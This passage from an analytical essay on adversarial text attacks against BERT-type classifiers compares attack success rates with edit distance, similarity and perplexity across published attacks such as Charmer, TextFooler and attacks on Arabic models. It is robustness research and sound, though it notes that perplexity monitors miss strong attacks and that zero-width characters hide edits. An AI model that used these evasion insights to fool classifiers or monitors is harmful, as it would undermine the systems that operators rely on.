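If strength and edit distance were unrelated, five attacks would have a correlation of +0.90 or higher in 5 of the 120 possible orders, or about 4% of the time. The six character attacks would have a correlation of −0.93 or lower in 8 of 720 orders, or about 1% of the time. But those six include two versions of Charmer. Without the fast version, the correlation is −0.90, and the chance of a result at least that low is about 4%.

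The attacks also aren't a random sample, which these odds require. Charmer's developers chose them and ran the attacks other than Charmer with default settings. A better check is to repeat the calculation on the other four datasets in the same paper. One of these, AG News, contains news articles. The other three are for tasks that compare two pieces of text, only one of which the attack may edit. CWBA has no results on those three.

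| Dataset | Word attacks | Character attacks |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | +0.90 | −0.93 |
| AG News | +0.90 | −0.94 |
| MNLI | +0.90 | −0.56 |
| QNLI | +0.90 | +0.10 |
| RTE | +0.30 | +0.20 |

The correlation for word attacks has the same sign on all five datasets, but the sign for character attacks varies because of one attack. On QNLI, the attack of Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton succeeded only 17.70% of the time, with an average edit distance of just 1.57. Leaving it out changes the character correlation from +0.10 to −0.80 on QNLI and from +0.20 to −0.60 on RTE.

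That attack seems less visible partly because it fails so often. If an attack fails on every difficult text, its average covers only the easy ones, which need few edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues give this explanation for an odd result of their own on RTE, where the fast version of Charmer made fewer edits than the full version (1.36 against 1.55) but succeeded less often (89.55% against 97.01%). If the full version also averaged 1.36 edits on the texts that the fast one could flip, it would have needed about 3.8 edits on each of the texts that only it flipped to bring its overall average to 1.55.

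Guo and colleagues deal with this by excluding attacks with much lower success rates from their comparison of text quality. Comparing two attacks only on the texts whose predicted label both flip would be better still.

### Better searches and looser constraints

An attack can have a high success rate because it searches well or because its rules allow more edits. A better search can reduce edit distance because it is more likely to find the one typo that flips the label, so it can stop sooner. Looser rules can increase edit distance by letting the attack keep changing words until the label flips.

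Comparing the two versions of Charmer nearly isolates the effect of the search, because they follow the same rules and differ only in how many positions they examine closely. On AG News, the full version succeeded more often than the fast one (98.51% against 95.86%) and made smaller edits (3.68 against 4.85).

*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) shows the effect of the rules most clearly. The researchers complain that new attacks often change the search and the rules at the same time, so nobody can tell which one raised the success rate. They ran ten search methods under three sets of rules, each made up of a source of replacement words and some limits on which replacements the attack could use. The table gives results against BERT on film-review sentences.

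| Source of replacements | Lowest ASR of the ten searches | Highest ASR | ASR of one beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 17.0% | 21.8% | 21.8% |
| WordNet, a thesaurus | 53.4% | 65.8% | 65.8% |
| HowNet, a dictionary of units of meaning | 48.8% | 82.4% | 81.2% |

The same beam search succeeded on about a fifth of the sentences under one set of rules and about four fifths under another. Every search did worse with word vectors than any search did under the other two sets of rules. Search quality mattered most with HowNet, presumably because there was more to find.

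A looser rule can be so powerful because it allows many more edited texts. If a text has $W$ words and each has $T$ permitted replacements, an attacker can produce $(T+1)^W-1$ edited texts. For a 20-word sentence, allowing 10 replacements per word instead of 5 multiplies that number by about 184,000.

This probably explains much of the +0.90 for word attacks, because those attacks differ a lot in which edits they allow. BAE, which has strict filters, changed the least on SST-2 and had the lowest success rate. But looser rules don't always lead to larger edits. Without its similarity check, TextFooler succeeded more often and changed fewer words, though its edits were worse paraphrases.

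A better search can make word attacks both more successful and less visible, as it does for character attacks. *TextHacker* (2022) compares two older searches against BERT on IMDB reviews, with up to 2,000 queries each. A genetic algorithm succeeded 50.9% of the time and changed 5.0% of the words. Particle swarm optimisation, the search that SememePSO uses, succeeded 60.3% of the time and changed 3.7%. The reviews it edited were also slightly more similar to the originals and had fewer new grammatical errors.

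*Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) presents HydraText, an attack that searches for small edits that cause a wrong label while keeping the text similar to the original. It changed fewer words than every rival attack on every dataset and kept similarity higher, with competitive success rates. Its success rate was marginally higher than TextFooler's on 12 of 15 datasets. These results show that an attacker can change fewer words without giving up much success. They aren't evidence that readers would notice less, because HydraText optimises these measures directly.

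### One attack with a larger budget

The trade-off is real when we compare an attack with itself. Let $\mathcal S_k(x)$ be the set of all texts within $k$ character edits of $x$. Anything within one edit is also within two, so

$$\mathcal S_1(x)\subseteq\mathcal S_2(x)\subseteq\mathcal S_3(x)\subseteq\cdots$$

Any text in $\mathcal S_1(x)$ that flips the label is still available when the limit rises to two. The definition therefore guarantees that the best achievable success rate can't fall as the limit rises.

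Charmer's search may miss the best edit, but raising its edit limit still can't lower its success rate, because it makes the same first edit whatever the limit is and stops as soon as the label flips. On SST-2, its success rate was 64.02% with one edit and 100% with up to 10. Since the average edit distance was 1.47, the remaining 36% of sentences needed about 2.3 edits on average. The higher limit raised the success rate by letting the attack change the harder sentences more visibly, while the easier ones still received a single edit.

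When two attacks use different methods, the stronger one is not necessarily more visible. With one edit per sentence, Charmer had nearly the same success rate as BAE, whose average edit distance was 10.10. An attacker with a poor search method can become both stronger and less visible by switching to a better one, and only then has to trade strength for lower visibility. Operators can expect a tighter limit on edits to weaken a given attack, but they can't assume that the attack with the smallest edits is the least dangerous.

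Published averages hide this distinction because they give a single point for each attack. A curve showing the share of texts flipped within one edit, two edits and so on would be more informative. If one attack's curve were above another's everywhere, that attack would be stronger at every edit distance.

### Six attacks on Arabic classifiers

In *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) fine-tuned five BERT-type language models to classify Arabic tweets as positive or negative, then attacked them in six ways. The losses in the table are percentage-point falls in accuracy. The averages are over the five models, and the amount of text changed is based on edit distance.

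| Attack | Level | Average loss | Largest loss | Text changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding diacritics (vowel marks) | characters | 50 | 92 | about 20% |
| Swapping similar-looking letters | characters | 49 | 94 | about 35% |
| Changing to a dialect spelling | characters | 14 | 31 | about 30% |
| Synonyms from a masked language model | words | 32 | 44 | over 60% for most models |
| Replacing conjunctions | words | 25 | 58 | low, by the paper's account |
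| Paraphrase | sentence | 76 | 85 | 83% |

Across the three levels, paraphrasing did the most damage on average and changed the most text, which fits the claimed trade-off. The character attacks only loosely fit the SST-2 pattern. Diacritics changed the least text and did the most damage, but similar-looking letters did almost as much damage and changed the most text of the three. The rank correlation is −0.5, which means very little with three attacks. Whether the two word attacks fit the trade-off depends on how loss is summarized, because synonyms changed more text and caused a larger average loss, but conjunctions caused the largest loss on a single model.

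The results for individual models also show that changing more of the text does not always lower accuracy more. Adding diacritics lowered AraBERT's accuracy by 92 points with 15% of the text changed, but lowered MARBERT's by only 5 points with 28.5% changed. The two models that lost the least accuracy, MARBERT and XLM-T, also had the most text changed, presumably because the attack kept adding marks when earlier ones had not changed the model's prediction.

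The Arabic evaluation therefore partly agrees with the SST-2 results, but it can't confirm the explanation based on search. Its character attacks don't select characters by importance, so the differences in strength come mainly from the kind of edit. The validity of the edits is also uncertain. Alajmi and colleagues note that diacritics can turn one Arabic word into another, and they produced the paraphrases with a summarisation model. In their example, a sentence describing a friend as someone who comforts you in hard times becomes only "the friend in hard times". They used automatic scores, not human readers, to check whether the meaning survived.

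### Four meanings of "visible"

So far, "visible" has mostly meant a large edit distance. *PivotAttack* measures stealth by the share of words changed, while *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* treats meaning, grammar, edit distance and suspicion as separate constraints. The choice of measure matters a great deal, so the next table repeats the SST-2 calculation with other measures. A positive number means stronger attacks were more visible.

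| Measure of visibility | All eleven attacks | Word attacks | Character attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher edit distance | −0.24 | +0.90 | −0.93 |
| Lower similarity | −0.09 | +0.60 | −0.12 |
| Higher perplexity | +0.19 | +0.10 | −0.03 |

The two strong correlations are both with edit distance. When similarity is used instead, the positive correlation among word attacks is weaker. The negative correlation among character attacks nearly disappears, largely because TextBugger has the second-lowest success rate in the table but the highest similarity.

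In both groups, an attack's success rate is almost unrelated to the perplexity of its text. GBDA and TextGrad include perplexity in their search, and they succeed fairly often while producing ordinary-looking text. CWBA is much weaker and produces the least probable text. An operator therefore can't rely on a perplexity monitor to catch the strongest attacks first.

Whether an attack looks subtle or destructive can depend on which similarity measure is used. In the Arabic evaluation, replacing conjunctions left cosine similarity above 90%, but a second score, based on the Universal Sentence Encoder, was only about 50%. Under the paper's formula, two embeddings at right angles score 50%, which would normally mean the texts are unrelated.

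How often people notice an attack is the hardest of the four measures to compare with strength, because Dyrmishi and colleagues tested only word attacks, and only three of those are among the eleven. Readers suspected BAE, the weakest of the three, least often. But they suspected TextFooler slightly less often than BERT-Attack, although TextFooler had a much higher success rate on SST-2. Three attacks are too few to show a trend, and the texts the readers saw came from different experiments.

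Edit distance is an especially poor guide to what people see when the edits are invisible. Khan and P inserted a zero-width space after every character, which produces a large edit distance but changes nothing on the reader's screen.
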